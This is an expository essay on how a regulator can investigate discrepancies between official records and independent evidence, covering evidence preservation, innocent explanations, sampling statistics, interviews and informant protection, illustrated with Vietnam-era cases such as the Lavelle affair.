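Most mismatches between records and independent evidence are not fraud. Before Nixon took office, Henry Kissinger prepared detailed questions about the Vietnam War for the agencies waging it. According to Nalty, their answers disagreed even on enemy strength, infiltration routes and Cambodia's importance to Hanoi. Kissinger concluded that "there was no consensus as to facts, much less as to policy." Agencies that use different sources and definitions can disagree that much without anyone lying.

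Suppose a security contractor's gate log shows that nobody entered the chemical plant on 28 June, the date in report 137. The regulator should first secure the originals of both records, including their edit histories, and record a hash of each. This has to happen before anyone telephones the plant, because a forger who is asked about one date will know which file to alter.

The regulator can then list the possible explanations and look for evidence that would distinguish them.

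| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The inspector mistyped the date | The testing instrument's memory gives another day, and the first filed copy already says 28 June |
| The gate system failed | It has no entries that day even for the guards |
| The inspector used another entrance | A camera or visitor book there shows the visit |
| Someone changed the date later | The first filed copy says 8 July |

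The list should include innocent explanations because an investigator who expects fraud may stop at the first evidence that fits it. Good records also protect people who act honestly. Lowenstein and Moose found that the American mission in Laos had made little effort to record why refugees had fled, so it could not refute claims that most of them were fleeing American bombing.

If the mismatch remains, the regulator should check more records from the same author, account and period, where false records are more likely. It should also check a random sample, because a targeted one cannot show how common the problem is. A random sample large enough to detect the problem may still be too small to estimate how common it is. If three of 14 records prove false, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 5 to 51 percent. Estimating a share near 20 percent to within five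 percentage points takes about 250 records.

The regulator should next interview the people who wrote the records. It should interview them separately and begin with open questions, such as how they spent that day, before showing anyone the gate log. Someone who sees the evidence first can fit a story to it. The regulator should also ask who designed the form and who approved the entry, since Major Hal Knight's false reports from the radar site followed a procedure that senior officials had set up.

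People with knowledge from another part of the organization can confirm or weaken an account. At the 1973 hearings, Gerald Greven, a former Air Force captain, testified that hospitals were on the target lists he had used to direct air strikes. The Air Force denied it, but Allan Stevenson, a former Army intelligence specialist, told the committee that North Vietnamese hospitals were the third priority for American bombers. Because Stevenson served in a different branch, he was a more useful witness than a second officer with the same lists would have been.

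Informants need protection throughout, because they often know which records to check. Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist, wrote the letter that set off the Lavelle inquiry. According to *Examining the Lavelle Affair*, the Air Force's inspector general then identified 28 missions, comprising 147 sorties, that had broken the rules of engagement and led to false reports, though Lavelle's defenders dispute this. Informants can suffer for speaking up, as Knight did when he objected to the false reports on Cambodia.

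A regulator can reduce the risk of exposing an informant by requesting more records than it needs. If an employee at the chemical plant points to three reports, requesting only those three may identify the employee to anyone who knows who handled them. A request for every report from that quarter would include those three and look like part of a routine inspection.
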